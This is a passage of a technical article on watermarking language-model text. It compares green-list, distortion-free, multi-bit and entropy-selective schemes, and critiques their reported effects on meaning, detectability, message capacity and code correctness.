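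Unlike prose, code can be run to test whether two choices are equivalent. Aaronson says most code has plenty of entropy, and he lists variable names, whitespace and the choice between c=a+b and c=b+a. If a and b are numbers, none of these choices changes the program's result. They can still matter to people, since a misleading variable name can waste an hour of the next programmer's time.

### Splitting synonyms between the lists

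One family of green-list methods forms such groups in advance. *WatME* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) starts from the problem that random lists can put every suitable word on the red list at once, as with "ocean" and "sea". With γ = 0.5, both are red about a quarter of the time, and the boost then favours words that don't fit.

WatME builds clusters of interchangeable words either from dictionaries such as WordNet or by giving a language model, LLaMA2, hand-made examples and asking it for synonyms. The clusters include only common words that the model stores as single tokens, and pairs that differ in grammar, such as "car" and "vehicles", are screened out. WatME changes only how the vocabulary is divided into green and red lists. It first splits each cluster separately, putting a share γ of its words on the green list and the rest on the red list. It then divides the remaining vocabulary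 at random until the green list reaches its usual size. With γ = 0.5, a cluster of two synonyms always has one word on each list.

Suppose "ocean" and "sea" each have a 49% probability, and the remaining 2% is spread over many words that don't fit. Under random lists with δ = 2, the chance of an unsuitable word rises from 2% to 7.9% when both synonyms are red, and it averages 3.3% over all keys. Under the cluster rule it stays at 2%, because the pair is half green, like the rest of the vocabulary, so its total probability doesn't change. Detection also improves, because the average green share at this position is 88%, compared with 71% under random lists.

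This depends on the words being equally good. If "ocean" has 80% and "sea" 18%, a key that makes "ocean" red lifts "sea" to 60%. This raises Gruber's question of whether the change matters, and the method assumes that it doesn't. Chen and colleagues admit that dictionary synonyms sometimes can't replace each other because words have several senses. Their proof that WatME picks suitable words more often also assumes a strong boost, and it measures suitability by the model's own ranking.

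Clusters also help only when the choice is between words with similar meanings. "Laugh" and "cry" belong in different clusters, as do "1931" and "1932", so one can still be green while the other is red. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary green-list marking hurts knowledge recall and logical reasoning more than it hurts fluent writing, as one would expect if much of the damage falls on choices where no synonym is available.

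### Which kinds of word carry the signal?

There is some reason to expect the signal to favour nouns and verbs over small grammatical words, which is the reverse of what one might expect if it sat mostly in idle wording. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tracked how language models' best guess for the next word changes from one processing layer to the next. At the tenth layer, the leading guess was almost twice as likely to be the final one for prepositions, determiners and punctuation as for nouns, verbs and adjectives. This suggests that content words take more working out, though how soon a model settles on a word is not quite the same as how sure it is at the end.

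The most detailed breakdown by word class comes from Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Linguistics-Aware LLM Watermarking via Syntactic Predictability*. Their scheme, STELA, is a green-list watermark whose strength depends on grammar. They tagged 20,000 human-written documents in each language with parts of speech and measured how predictable the next tag is, given the tags before it. The result is a number λ between 0 and 1:

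λ = H(next tag | preceding tags) / log K,

where K is the number of different tags that ever follow that context. English uses one preceding tag, and Chinese and Korean use three. At each step the software multiplies δ by λ, so the boost is weak where grammar dictates what kind of word comes next. The detector multiplies each token's contribution by the same λ. It needs a part-of-speech tagger, but no access to the language model.

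Park and colleagues then divided the total z-score among three classes of word. Content words are nouns, names, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and interjections. Function words are prepositions, determiners, pronouns, auxiliaries, conjunctions, particles and numerals. The third class is everything else, mostly punctuation and symbols.

| Language | Text | Content words' share of z-score | Function words' share |
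|---|---|---|---|
| English | Stories | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| Chinese | News | 67.1% | not above 32.9% |
| Korean | Web text | 74.4% | not above 25.6% |

These figures show that the signal isn't confined to function words. In Chinese and Korean, content words carry most of it. But the figures don't show that a content word carries more signal than a function word does, because they are shares of a total, and a class of words can have a large share simply by having many members.

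The English result is close to what the frequency of each word type would predict. In hand-tagged collections such as the English Web Treebank, content words by this definition make up a little under half of all tokens, and function words about two fifths. The comparison is rough, since stories use more pronouns than web pages do, but it gives no sign that either class carries much more of the signal than its share of tokens. Korean attaches many of its grammatical markers to the end of content words, where English uses separate words, so a count of Korean words will contain few function words whatever the watermark does. Different proportions of word types could therefore produce much of the variation between languages that Park and colleagues read as evidence that STELA tracks each language's structure.

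STELA's own design also shapes the result. λ measures how much the grammatical class of the next word can vary, but the room for a watermark depends on how much the word itself can vary. A noun or an adjective usually follows "the", so λ should be fairly low and the mark weak there, even though thousands of nouns may be possible. Park and colleagues compared λ with token entropy, averaged over sentences in 500 English texts, and found a correlation of 0.351, which means the two share about 12% of their variance. A scheme that boosts every position equally could split its signal between the classes quite differently.

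Word class is also a poor guide to importance. Numerals count as function words here, although a wrong price or year makes a statement false. Standard tagging rules treat "not" as a particle, so it counts as a function word like "the", even though it reverses the meaning of a sentence. "Nearly" and "almost" are adverbs, so they count as content words.

STELA improved detection most clearly in Korean. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 95.0 to 96.0% of watermarked Korean texts from three small models, against 90.2 to 94.8% for the ordinary green-list scheme. In English, its detection rate ranged from 1.2 points lower to 2 points higher than the ordinary scheme's. Perplexity was similar for the two schemes. Park and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 choose the more natural of two English texts in 1,000 comparisons. It preferred STELA in 521 and the ordinary scheme in 475, with four ties. They take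 this as confirmation that STELA's text reads more naturally, but the gap is only about one and a half standard deviations and could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.1 also picked whichever text came second about two thirds of the time, a much larger effect than its preference for STELA.

### What a trained watermark spares

Another approach is to train a watermark to preserve meaning and then see where it weakens. *Token-Specific Watermarking with Enhanced Detectability and Semantic Coherence for Large Language Models* (Huo, Somayajula and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed γ and δ with two small neural networks. The networks read the preceding token and together set the size of the green list and the strength of the boost for the next one. Training rewards both a high z-score and a high similarity between the marked text and unmarked text from the same model, measured by a separate program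 that turns sentences into lists of numbers.

The trained networks set both values low after determiners and adjectives and high after punctuation. In the training texts, a noun followed a determiner 70% of the time and an adjective 56% of the time, while almost any kind of word could follow punctuation. Huo and colleagues infer that the low values protect nouns, which are usually the model's top choice in those positions. The averages come from only ten texts of 200 tokens each, but the networks were trained without any rule about parts of speech, so the pattern is some evidence that interfering with nouns harms quality.

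It is also evidence against treating marked positions as unimportant to the meaning. If marking were harmless wherever the next token is uncertain, there would have been little reason for training to weaken the watermark before nouns, where the choice is often wide. But the network's only input is the preceding token, so it applies the same setting after every "the", whether or not the noun that follows is important.

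Huo and colleagues give an example of the damage they wanted to avoid. In a news story about a plan to change how a city taxes small businesses' property, the ordinary green-list continuation has a property-tax agent say that it will be "a single income property-income tax scheme". The word "income" was on the green list, and Huo and colleagues describe it as less relevant to the main idea. The result is garbled and turns a plan about property tax into something about income. In their own version, the network weakened the watermark after "all", and the next word was "commercial", a red token that fits the subject. They picked the prompt at random, but it is one prompt, and they did not show what else the unmarked model might have written there.

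*Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026) goes further in accounting for each token's importance. It criticises methods that adjust strength for a whole green list and ignore differences between the tokens on it. Its scheme, for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, condenses that reasoning into a single vector. It then gives a bigger boost to green tokens that fit the vector and penalises those that would disrupt the answer. Closeness to the topic is still an imperfect stand-in for meaning, since "1931" and "1932" are equally on topic even when only one is correct.

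### Direct tests of changed meaning

Few studies directly examine whether watermarked token choices change what a text says. Dang, Lai and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Robust LLM Watermarking with Minimal Semantic Distortion for IP Protection*. They argue that preserving the next-token distribution does not ensure that the facts stay the same, because one different token early on can lead to different names and details later. In their example, LLaMA-2 writes a news item about QVC's Black Friday sales. The unmarked version contains seven named entities, which they define to include times. The green-list version keeps two of them and introduces Wal-Mart, while the SynthID version adds a "28-hour marathon of deals".

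Dang and colleagues are right that the two texts say different things, but the texts are separate answers to the same prompt. Two unmarked answers would also differ in their names and details, since the model samples each one afresh. The comparison doesn't include a second unmarked answer, so it can't separate the effect of the watermark from the effect of sampling again. Under a distortion-free scheme, a "28-hour marathon" is as likely with the watermark as without it, on average over keys.

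Huo and colleagues compared their method with a distortion-free scheme and reported a similarity to unmarked text of 0.713 for their own and 0.655 for the other. The distortion-free scheme scored 0.677 when both methods drew from the model's top 50 tokens. This comparison has the same gap, because it leaves out how similar two unmarked answers are to each other. A distortion-free scheme should match that baseline on average. Without the baseline, a low score may only reflect how varied the model's answers are.

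Dang and colleagues' scheme, SafeSeal, avoids the problem by editing a finished text. It leaves names and times alone and replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with synonyms that a small language model proposes. It drops any synonym that changes the sentence too much, according to an automatic similarity measure, and picks among the rest with a keyed tournament. Because the original text is available, anyone can compare the two versions word by word. The paper reports a similarity of 0.983 out of 1 and presents the substitutions as preserving meaning.

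Its sample passage suggests otherwise. "Home appliances" became "home accessories", "breaks and giveaways" became "changes and promotions", and "said" became "agreed" in a remark by Rose. The first change would matter to a shopper looking for a washing machine. The example supports Gruber's view of synonyms more strongly than his own sentences do, and it shows that a single wrong noun may barely change an average similarity score.

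A stricter test would keep the surrounding text fixed and ask readers whether each word swap caused by the boost or the key changed the meaning, correctness or tone. None of these studies did that, so the share of a watermark carried by unimportant word choices remains unmeasured.

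## How much watermark can a passage hold?

A watermark's capacity can mean two things. If the detector only has to return a yes or a no, capacity is the amount of evidence a passage of a given length can provide. If the watermark also carries a message, such as a user number, capacity is the number of message bits the key holder can read back. Both are measured in bits and limited by the model's uncertainty.

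If a model gives an answer with probability P, a distortion-free watermark can put at most log₂(1/P) bits of evidence in it, which is the answer's surprisal. Suppose the detector flags this answer whenever the marked model writes it. Averaged over keys, the marked model still writes it with probability P, and only under keys that make the detector flag it. Those keys must therefore make up at least a share P of all keys, so if a person happens to write the same answer, the detector flags it with probability at least P. An answer that the model gives one time in a thousand therefore can't be reliably detected with a false-alarm rate below one in a thousand. That rate takes about 10 bits of evidence, and one in a million takes about 20.

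The same limit applies to watermarks that carry a message. A 24-bit message has about 16.8 million possible values, and each needs its own version of the answer, so the answer must have at least 24 bits of entropy.

### Evidence per token

Practical schemes collect less than this. For Gumbel-max the amount has an exact formula. In unmarked text, a token's keyed number R is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In marked text, a token that had probability p has an R that leans towards 1, with density r^(1/p − 1)/p. The average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is the evidence that the token supplies:

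log₂(1/p) − (1 − p)/ln 2 bits.

The first term is the token's surprisal, which is the upper limit, and the second is the part the scheme doesn't use. Averaging over the tokens the model might draw gives H − (1 − Σp²)/ln 2, where H is the Shannon entropy of the position. The table applies this to the weather sentence ("The weather today was cold and") and to two simpler cases. The values are for a detector that knows the model's probabilities, so real detectors do somewhat worse.

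| Position | Entropy (bits) | Evidence per token (bits) | Tokens for 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equally likely tokens | 2.00 | 0.92 | 22 |
| Weather sentence, temperature 2 | 1.47 | 0.59 | 34 |
| Weather sentence, temperature 1 | 1.20 | 0.49 | 40 |
| Two equally likely tokens | 1.00 | 0.28 | 72 |
| Weather sentence, temperature 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 67 |
| Weather sentence, temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 73 |

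Evidence adds up across tokens, and each extra bit halves the false-alarm rate the detector can achieve, so a long passage of ordinary prose can be enough for a near-certain verdict even when no single sentence in it is. The position after "Principia", where the model gives "Mathematica" a 97% probability, adds 0.16 bits on average, but almost all of that comes from the 3% of cases where the model gets the title wrong. When it writes "Mathematica", the position adds less than a thousandth of a bit.

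Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), who introduced SynthID-Text in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, also name length and entropy as the main influences on detection. Their scheme uses up entropy through a tournament. The software draws candidate tokens from the model's distribution and pairs them off. A keyed function gives each candidate a 0 or a 1. A 1 beats a 0, and ties are broken at random. The winners meet in the next layer, which uses a new keyed function.

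Suppose two tokens are equally likely. Half of all pairs then contain both tokens, and the winner of a mixed pair has a value of 1 three-quarters of the time. The first layer therefore raises the average value in the text from 0.5 to 0.625. For half the keys, though, that layer also shifts the odds between the two tokens to 75:25, which makes mixed pairs rarer in the second layer. The average value there is only 0.609, and later layers add less still. Dathathri and colleagues use 30 layers and note that detection does not keep improving as they add more. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that entropy and detectability both fall from layer to layer in stacks of this kind, and recommends weaker layers that leave more entropy for later ones.

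### Short answers, corrections, translations and code

Perplexity gives a rough estimate of a text's entropy, because its base-2 logarithm is the average surprise per token in bits. *QuantileMark* (Zhu, Huang and Wan, 2026) reports a perplexity of 7.7 (about 2.9 bits per token) for unmarked web-text continuations by Llama-2-7B and 2.6 (about 1.4 bits) for answers to open-ended questions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The true entropies are probably a little lower if the perplexity was computed with a model other than the one that wrote the text.

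At an average of 1.4 bits per token, a 300-token answer has about 420 bits, far more than detection needs. A five-token answer has 7, so even a perfect scheme could not get its false-alarm rate much below one in 130. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists very short passages among the texts that may lack a detectable mark. The bits are also spread unevenly within a text, so a quoted passage of well-known facts may hold almost none of the evidence.

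A watermark is harder to detect in proofread text than the text's length suggests. If a model returns a 500-token essay in which it changed 20 tokens, and every change was a completely open choice, the green-list scheme at γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 adds an average of 7.6 green tokens beyond those expected by chance. Chance variation over 500 tokens has a standard deviation of 11.2, so the average z is only 0.7. Testing only the 20 changed tokens would give 3.4, but the finished essay doesn't show which tokens changed. Most real corrections add fewer green tokens than this because they have a single right answer, such as "there" for "their".

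Translation leaves more freedom in word choice than copying but less than free composition. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (Le, Ritter and Goyal, 2026) tests the green-list scheme, tuned to preserve quality, on several tasks. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector caught 92% of marked news continuations but only 11% of marked translations of 8 to 10 German sentences. The two tasks used different models, so the gap is not due to text type alone.

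Code and mathematics have less entropy than web text. *WaterMod* found lower mean Shannon and spike entropy per token when the small model Qwen-2.5-1.5B wrote solutions to school arithmetic problems (the GSM8K benchmark) or short Python programs (MBPP+) than when it continued news-like web text. The green-list watermark was mostly harder to detect where entropy was lower. Its AUROC, the chance that a random marked text outscores a random unmarked one (50% is guessing), was 81% on news, 72% on code and 44% on arithmetic. The settings were unfavourable to detection. With δ at 1 and no random sampling, a green token could replace a more probable red one only if it had at least 37% of the red token's probability.

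*WaterMod*'s own scheme scored 100% on the same arithmetic problems, but its design suggests that the score comes largely from tokens the model would have chosen anyway, so it isn't good evidence that low-entropy text can hold a strong mark. The software ranks tokens by probability, counting from zero, and makes either the even or the odd ranks green. At low-entropy positions it nearly always chooses the even ranks, which include the most probable token, and the model then writes that token, as it would have done without a watermark. The detector reruns the model and counts those tokens as green. Human solutions contain fewer of them, so the scheme separates this model's text from human text very well. The reported comparison is only with human writing, though, and an unmarked solution by the same model would probably score almost as high.

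### Do better models hold less watermark?

Dathathri and colleagues write that larger or more advanced models tend to have less uncertainty, or entropy, in their next-token predictions. They add that training on human feedback can reduce entropy further, an effect known as mode collapse. Such training rewards answers that raters prefer, so probability concentrates on a narrower set of responses.

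Measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree, though none isolates the cause. Zhu and colleagues put 24-bit watermarks into 300 tokens of text by the two models above. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they could detect MPAC, a biased scheme, in 98% of the base model's texts and 81% of the instruction-tuned model's. For StealthInk, a distortion-free scheme, detection fell from 79% to 24%. The base model continued news text while the tuned model answered questions, so the change of task may explain some of the drop. Le and colleagues kept the news task and used the chat version of Llama-2-7B, whose unmarked continuations had a perplexity of 3.4. Zhu and colleagues measured 7.7 for the base version, but the two teams may have sampled and scored text differently. *GaussMark* (2025), whose scheme hides its signal in the model's weights, found the instruction-tuned Phi3.5-Mini particularly hard to watermark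 and linked this to the much lower entropy of its text.

Model size has a similar effect in watermarking by rephrasing, where a model rewrites an existing text and marks the new version. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) found that larger models gave better text at a given watermark strength, but only small models could reach the highest strengths. Small models are less certain about the next word, which leaves more room for a signal but also makes their writing worse.

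Better prediction alone won't eliminate the room for a watermark, because even a perfect predictor of human writing would be uncertain wherever people differ in what they write next. Training that rewards particular answers, however, can reduce a model's entropy below that of human writing. These experiments used open models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show how much entropy per token the largest models of late 2026 have. Mistral's high detection rates on 256-token responses suggest that a page of current prose still has enough entropy for a detectable watermark.

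Sampling settings can matter as much as the model. In the table, halving the temperature cuts the evidence in the weather sentence by 40%, and a top-p of 0.9 cuts it by 45%. Top-p has an especially strong effect at peaked positions. At 0.95, it removes every alternative wherever the most likely token already has at least 95% of the probability, which leaves no randomness for a watermark that works through the random draw.

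Anthropic warns that six of its older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not carry the mark reliably if a user sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Lost entropy would explain this only for low temperatures and tight cut-offs, and the warning also covers settings that would add entropy. The warning does not apply to newer models such as Opus 4.7 or Fable 5.2. Anthropic gives no reason, but the cause may lie in how it fitted the watermark to the older models.

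### The entropy of a whole answer

A text can have many possible wordings even when almost every word in it seems determined by the words before it. Suppose a German sentence has eight equally good English translations, each beginning with a different word, and the first word determines the rest. The translation has three bits of entropy, all at the first position, so someone who looks only at the later tokens can't tell that other translations were possible.

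*Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) defines the entropy of a response as its average surprisal over everything the model might answer. By the chain rule, this equals the sum of the next-token entropies at each position, averaged over the possible beginnings. There are too many beginnings to compute this exactly, so the paper estimates it by averaging over four sampled 100-token answers per prompt, then studies detection separately for prompts with low and high estimates.

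Le and colleagues argue that token-level watermarks waste much of this entropy. They also write that summing token entropies along one sampled text tends to underestimate the total. This is wrong in general, because the chain rule makes the sum correct on average when the model samples normally. The sum does fall short along the most probable wordings, which low-temperature sampling favours. Their point about waste is stronger. In the eight-translation example, a green list covering half the vocabulary can extract at most one of the three bits, since half of all unmarked sentences would also start with a green word. Gumbel-max would extract 1.7 bits.

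SeqMark marks whole sentences. Earlier sentence-level methods convert each sentence into a vector representing its meaning, use a key to divide the vector space into green and red regions, and have the model redraw the sentence until it lands in a green one. This works badly for translation, because good translations mean nearly the same thing and so fall in the same region. If that region is red, the model must either write a bad translation or leave the sentence unmarked. SeqMark first draws 50 likely translations and subtracts their average vector from each, which magnifies the small differences between them, and only then divides the space. The average similarity between candidates fell from 0.97 under SemStamp, an earlier method, to 0.01 under SeqMark.

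SeqMark detected 77% of marked single-sentence translations, compared with 37% for the green-list scheme, with almost no change in an automatic quality score. But 23% of the sentences it flagged were unmarked. If the test had equal numbers of marked and unmarked sentences, the false-alarm rate was about 23%. That is roughly what one would expect if a quarter of the regions were green, since a single sentence can only land in a green or a red region. On paragraphs of 8 to 10 sentences, SeqMark detected every marked translation at a 1% false-alarm rate. If a quarter of the regions were green, all the sentences in a nine-sentence text would land in green regions by chance about once in 262,000 texts. The detector needs the model and must reproduce the 50 sampled translations exactly.

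In theory, more entropy can also help a watermark survive edits. The undetectable scheme of Mazor and colleagues, which needs one bit of entropy in a fixed share of the tokens, survives random word substitutions. An older scheme needs less than one bit per token, but it works only if a long block of the text stays unchanged. Mazor and colleagues also show why low entropy limits how much editing a watermark can survive. Suppose every token in a text is "Zero" or "One" with equal probability. Changing up to half of the tokens can turn the text into any of at least half the texts of that length. A detector that still recognised it after such changes would flag at least half of all random texts of this kind. The theorems apply to "sufficiently long" stretches and give no practical word count.

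### What message bits cost

The usual way to put a message into text is to extend the green-list method. At each step, a hash of the preceding tokens selects one bit of the message, and that bit determines which half of the vocabulary the software favours. MPAC works this way, sometimes using quarters of the vocabulary to encode two bits at a time. To read the message, the key holder groups the tokens by message position and takes a majority vote for each bit.

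A detector that accepts any 24-bit message has 16.8 million chances to find an accidental match. It therefore needs about 24 bits of evidence in addition to the 20 bits required for a one-in-a-million false-alarm rate. If each position has two equally likely tokens, this raises the required passage length from 72 tokens to about 158.

*ArcMark* (Gilani, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) proves that no distortion-free scheme can do better than Gumbel-max when two tokens are equally likely and the detector lacks the model's probabilities. The paper treats the watermark as a noisy communication channel, whose capacity is the most message bits per token that a decoder can recover with vanishing error as the text grows. If the two tokens are drawn at random from a large vocabulary, the capacity is 1 − 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.279 bits, which equals the evidence Gumbel-max collects at that position. This is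 less than the position's full bit of entropy because the decoder sees the chosen token without knowing which other one the model might have written. Real text is less regular than this case, so the figure is a benchmark and doesn't predict the capacity of ordinary prose.

A longer message spreads the same evidence over more bits. *StealthInk* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) embedded messages of three lengths in 200-token news continuations by Llama-2-7B. Unmarked text had a perplexity of 8.0.

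| Scheme | Message | Caught at 1% false alarms | Bits read correctly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StealthInk | 24 bits | 84.8% | 87.5% | 7.1 |
| StealthInk | 36 bits | 74.8% | 83.3% | 7.1 |
| StealthInk | 48 bits | 61.9% | 78.7% | 7.0 |
| MPAC | 24 bits | 98.5% | 94.4% | 10.2 |
| MPAC | 36 bits | 98.2% | 89.3% | 9.4 |
| MPAC | 48 bits | 98.0% | 86.1% | 10.1 |

Perplexity stays level as the message grows under both MPAC and StealthInk, because the message affects which tokens the software favors, not how strongly. MPAC's boost raises perplexity at every message length, while StealthInk's perplexity stays near that of unmarked text. A biased scheme like MPAC can recover accuracy with a stronger boost. *BiMark* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that raising MPAC's δ from 1 to 1.5 for 32-bit messages in 300 tokens increased the share of correct bits from 74% to 85% and perplexity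 from 7.7 to 8.4. A distortion-free scheme like StealthInk has no boost to strengthen, so a longer message must lower accuracy, weaken detection or require more text.

StealthInk uses the key to shuffle the vocabulary at each step. The message bit picks half of the shuffled list, and the software sets the probability of some tokens in that half to zero and doubles the probability of others outside it. Averaged over all shuffles, each token keeps its original probability. BiMark splits the vocabulary in two and uses a fair coin to choose which half to favour. The coin is the XOR of the message bit and a random bit from the key, which is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match. Because the key bit is random, neither half is favoured on average, whatever the message, and the key holder can undo the XOR to recover the message bit.

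In Feng and colleagues' tests on 300-token texts, perplexity stayed nearly level, at 4.6 with an 8-bit message and 4.8 with 32 bits, while the share of bits recovered correctly fell from 98% to 90%. In Gilani and colleagues' test, perplexity for their own scheme was also level, at 3.9, 3.8 and 3.9 for messages of 16, 24 and 32 bits, compared with 3.9 for unmarked text. BiMark's perplexity in the same test was 4.1 to 4.2, more than three standard errors above that of unmarked text, which its theory does not predict.

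A message can be useless even when most of its bits are correct. If errors are independent, 90% accuracy per bit recovers a whole 32-bit message only about 3% of the time, and one wrong bit in a user number points to a different user. Gilani and colleagues therefore judge schemes by whether the whole message is recovered correctly.

Giving the decoder access to the model recovers some of the lost capacity. QuantileMark lines up the possible next tokens by probability on a scale from 0 to 1, where each token's length equals its probability. It divides the scale into four equal parts and uses two message bits to select which part to sample from. The decoder reruns the model to see which parts each token could have come from. A token with probability 0.8 covers three parts and a fifth of the fourth, so it reveals little about the message. Zhu and colleagues show that a token can't reveal more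 than its surprisal, here 0.32 bits. In a question-answering test with 24-bit messages in 300-token passages, QuantileMark still read 95% of the bits correctly, compared with 74% for StealthInk.

Long messages can also make it harder to tell whether a text is watermarked at all. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking*, note that many decoders return the nearest valid message for any text, even an unmarked one. On 200-token texts with a tenth of the words swapped for synonyms, they measured false-alarm rates of about 50% for MPAC and over 90% for a scheme with built-in error correction. Jiang and colleagues had found the same two schemes highly detectable at 1% false alarms, but on unedited text and with a threshold set from unmarked samples. Kim and colleagues' own scheme repeats a short message in separate blocks and checks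 each block against the exact pattern the estimated message should have produced there. It caught 96.5% of the marked texts with 2% false alarms, but it carries a smaller payload.

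## Does keeping the watermark off predictable tokens save quality?

Watermarking predictable tokens with a green list adds almost no signal and can still introduce errors, so an obvious fix is to leave those tokens unwatermarked. In code, this recovers most of the correct programs that the plain green-list scheme loses, and it makes the watermark much easier to detect in short programs. The potential gain is smaller in ordinary prose, and most of these selective watermarks need a language model for detection, which the plain scheme does not.

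### Marking only the uncertain tokens

SWEET, the scheme from *Who Wrote this Code?*, adds one condition to the green-list algorithm. Before each token the software computes the Shannon entropy of the next-token distribution. If the entropy is above a fixed threshold τ, the software adds δ to the green tokens as usual. Otherwise it draws from the model's own distribution. The detector runs the text through the model again, recomputes each entropy, drops the tokens that do not exceed τ and applies the usual z-score to the rest:

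z = (G_h − γN_h) / √(N_h γ(1 − γ)).

Here N_h is the number of tokens above the threshold, and G_h is the number of those that are green. The thresholds run from 0.3 to 1.2 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a choice among four has 1.39.

In one problem from the HumanEval benchmark, the model's top choice after "return" was "sum", which was correct. The plain scheme had put "sum" on the red list and "mean" on the green list, so the model wrote "mean" and the program failed. The table shows how SWEET handles a similar line, `return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)`, using invented probabilities. The alternatives to "return" are three other ways to start the line, at 20%, 15% and 5%. The alternatives to "sum" are "mean" at 15% and "float" at 10%, and every other token has a single alternative. The last column shows a different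 method, EWD, described below.

| Token | Its probability | Entropy (nats) | SWEET, τ = 0.6 | SWEET, τ = 0.9 | EWD weight, relative to "return" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| return | 60% | 1.06 | marked | marked | 1.00 |
| sum | 75% | 0.73 | marked | skipped | 0.68 |
| ( | 99.9% | 0.01 | skipped | skipped | 0.00 |
| numbers | 97% | 0.13 | skipped | skipped | 0.10 |
| ) | 98% | 0.10 | skipped | skipped | 0.07 |
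| / | 95% | 0.20 | skipped | skipped | 0.16 |
| len | 96% | 0.17 | skipped | skipped | 0.13 |
| ( | 99.9% | 0.01 | skipped | skipped | 0.00 |
| numbers | 99% | 0.06 | skipped | skipped | 0.03 |
| ) | 98% | 0.10 | skipped | skipped | 0.07 |

With τ at 0.6, the software marks two tokens out of ten. Suppose both are green, and four of the other eight are green by chance. The plain detector counts six green tokens out of ten, for a z-score of 0.63. SWEET's detector counts only the two marked tokens, both green, for a z-score of 1.41.

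The threshold of 0.6 does not protect "sum", though. If "mean" is green and "sum" and "float" are red, the boost at δ = 2 cuts the chance of "sum" from 75% to 38% and raises "mean" from 15% to 57%. Python has no built-in function called "mean", so the program would probably crash. A threshold of 0.9 protects "sum" but leaves only one token in ten to carry the signal. It also leaves every choice between two tokens unwatermarked, including harmless ones such as naming a variable "total" or "result", because the entropy of a two-way choice never exceeds 0.69 nats.

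In code too, entropy doesn't measure how much depends on the choice of a token. As the entropy threshold rises, the share of names (mostly of variables and functions) among SWEET's marked tokens grows from 26% to 63%, while indentation almost disappears. Names are a good place for a watermark, but the share of reserved words such as "if", "for" and "return" also grows, from 12% to 20%, and those words control what the program does.

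Dropping tokens helps the detector only up to a point. Because z grows with the square root of the number of tokens counted, a threshold that keeps a quarter of them must at least double the excess rate of green tokens, or detection gets worse. Short programs reach this limit quickly. The HumanEval programs in the SWEET tests averaged 59 tokens. If two in ten are marked, z would be only 3.5 even if all 12 or so marked tokens were green. The code experiments therefore mostly report how many marked programs a detector catches while falsely flagging up to 5% of human-written ones, a far looser standard than z = 4.

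### Weighting the count instead

The method of Lu and colleagues, EWD, leaves the writing alone. The software marks every token as in the plain scheme, and the detector gives each token a weight W that rises with its entropy:

z = (Σ W over green tokens − γ Σ W) / √(γ(1 − γ) Σ W²).

In the basic version, W is the token's spike entropy minus the lowest possible spike entropy, so a fully predictable token has a weight of zero. In the line of code above, "return" counts about ten times as much as the first "numbers". Unlike SWEET, EWD needs no threshold, so a token that would fall just below SWEET's threshold still counts.

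Because only the detector changes, Lu and colleagues could run three detectors on the same watermarked programs, written by StarCoder, an open coding model, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. On HumanEval, the plain count caught 41.4% of them, SWEET's count 66.7% and EWD 69.2%. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the figures were 34.8%, 65.0% and 74.4%. On news text and basketball reports of about 200 tokens, the plain count already caught at least 98.5% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, so the other two could improve on it very little.

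EWD doesn't improve quality by itself, since the text is the same. It can help indirectly, because a better detector works with a weaker boost. A comparison in *Invisible Entropy* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is consistent with this. With the plain scheme and settings tuned for detection, StarCoder solved 25.3% of the HumanEval problems, and the detector caught 65.2% of the programs. With EWD and the milder settings used for it, StarCoder solved 29.5%, and the detector caught 78.0%.

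### Results on programming benchmarks

The main SWEET experiment used StarCoder at a temperature of 0.2, with τ at 1.2. For each scheme, the researchers tried several values of γ and δ, with δ between 0.5 and 4. On each benchmark, they picked the scheme's best detection among settings that kept the pass rate within roughly 10% of the unmarked model's, and its best pass rate among settings with an AUROC of at least 0.9. They do not list the δ behind each result, and they chose the settings on the test problems, which inflates both schemes' results. The DS-1000 benchmark consists of data-science problems.

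| Benchmark | Correct, no watermark | Settings chosen for | Plain: correct | Plain: caught | SWEET: correct | SWEET: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | quality | 29.6% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 83.5% |
| HumanEval | 33.4% | detection | 25.3% | 65.2% | 32.6% | 83.5% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | quality | 34.5% | 17.8% | 33.8% | 59.0% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | detection | 24.2% | 71.8% | 33.2% | 54.8% |
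| DS-1000 | 26.3% | quality | 23.9% | 15.2% | 23.7% | 38.4% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | detection | 8.6% | 79.3% | 18.8% | 64.9% |

The quality rows for MBPP and DS-1000 give the cleanest comparison, because the pass rates there almost match. SWEET's detector caught about three times as many programs as the plain scheme's on MBPP and two and a half times as many on DS-1000. In the detection rows, the plain scheme lowered StarCoder's pass rate by 8, 14 and 18 points on the three benchmarks, and SWEET lowered it by 1, 5 and 8. But the plain detector caught more programs in those rows on MBPP and DS-1000, so part of SWEET's lead in correct programs comes from a weaker watermark. Even with SWEET, StarCoder lost more than a quarter of the DS-1000 programs it would otherwise have got right.

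SWEET's advantage is smaller in longer code. For whole Python classes, whose human-written solutions average 352 tokens, the plain detector caught 84% and SWEET's caught 92%. In Java, SWEET produced correct programs slightly more often than the plain scheme, but its detector caught 45.7%, compared with 51.8% for the plain detector.

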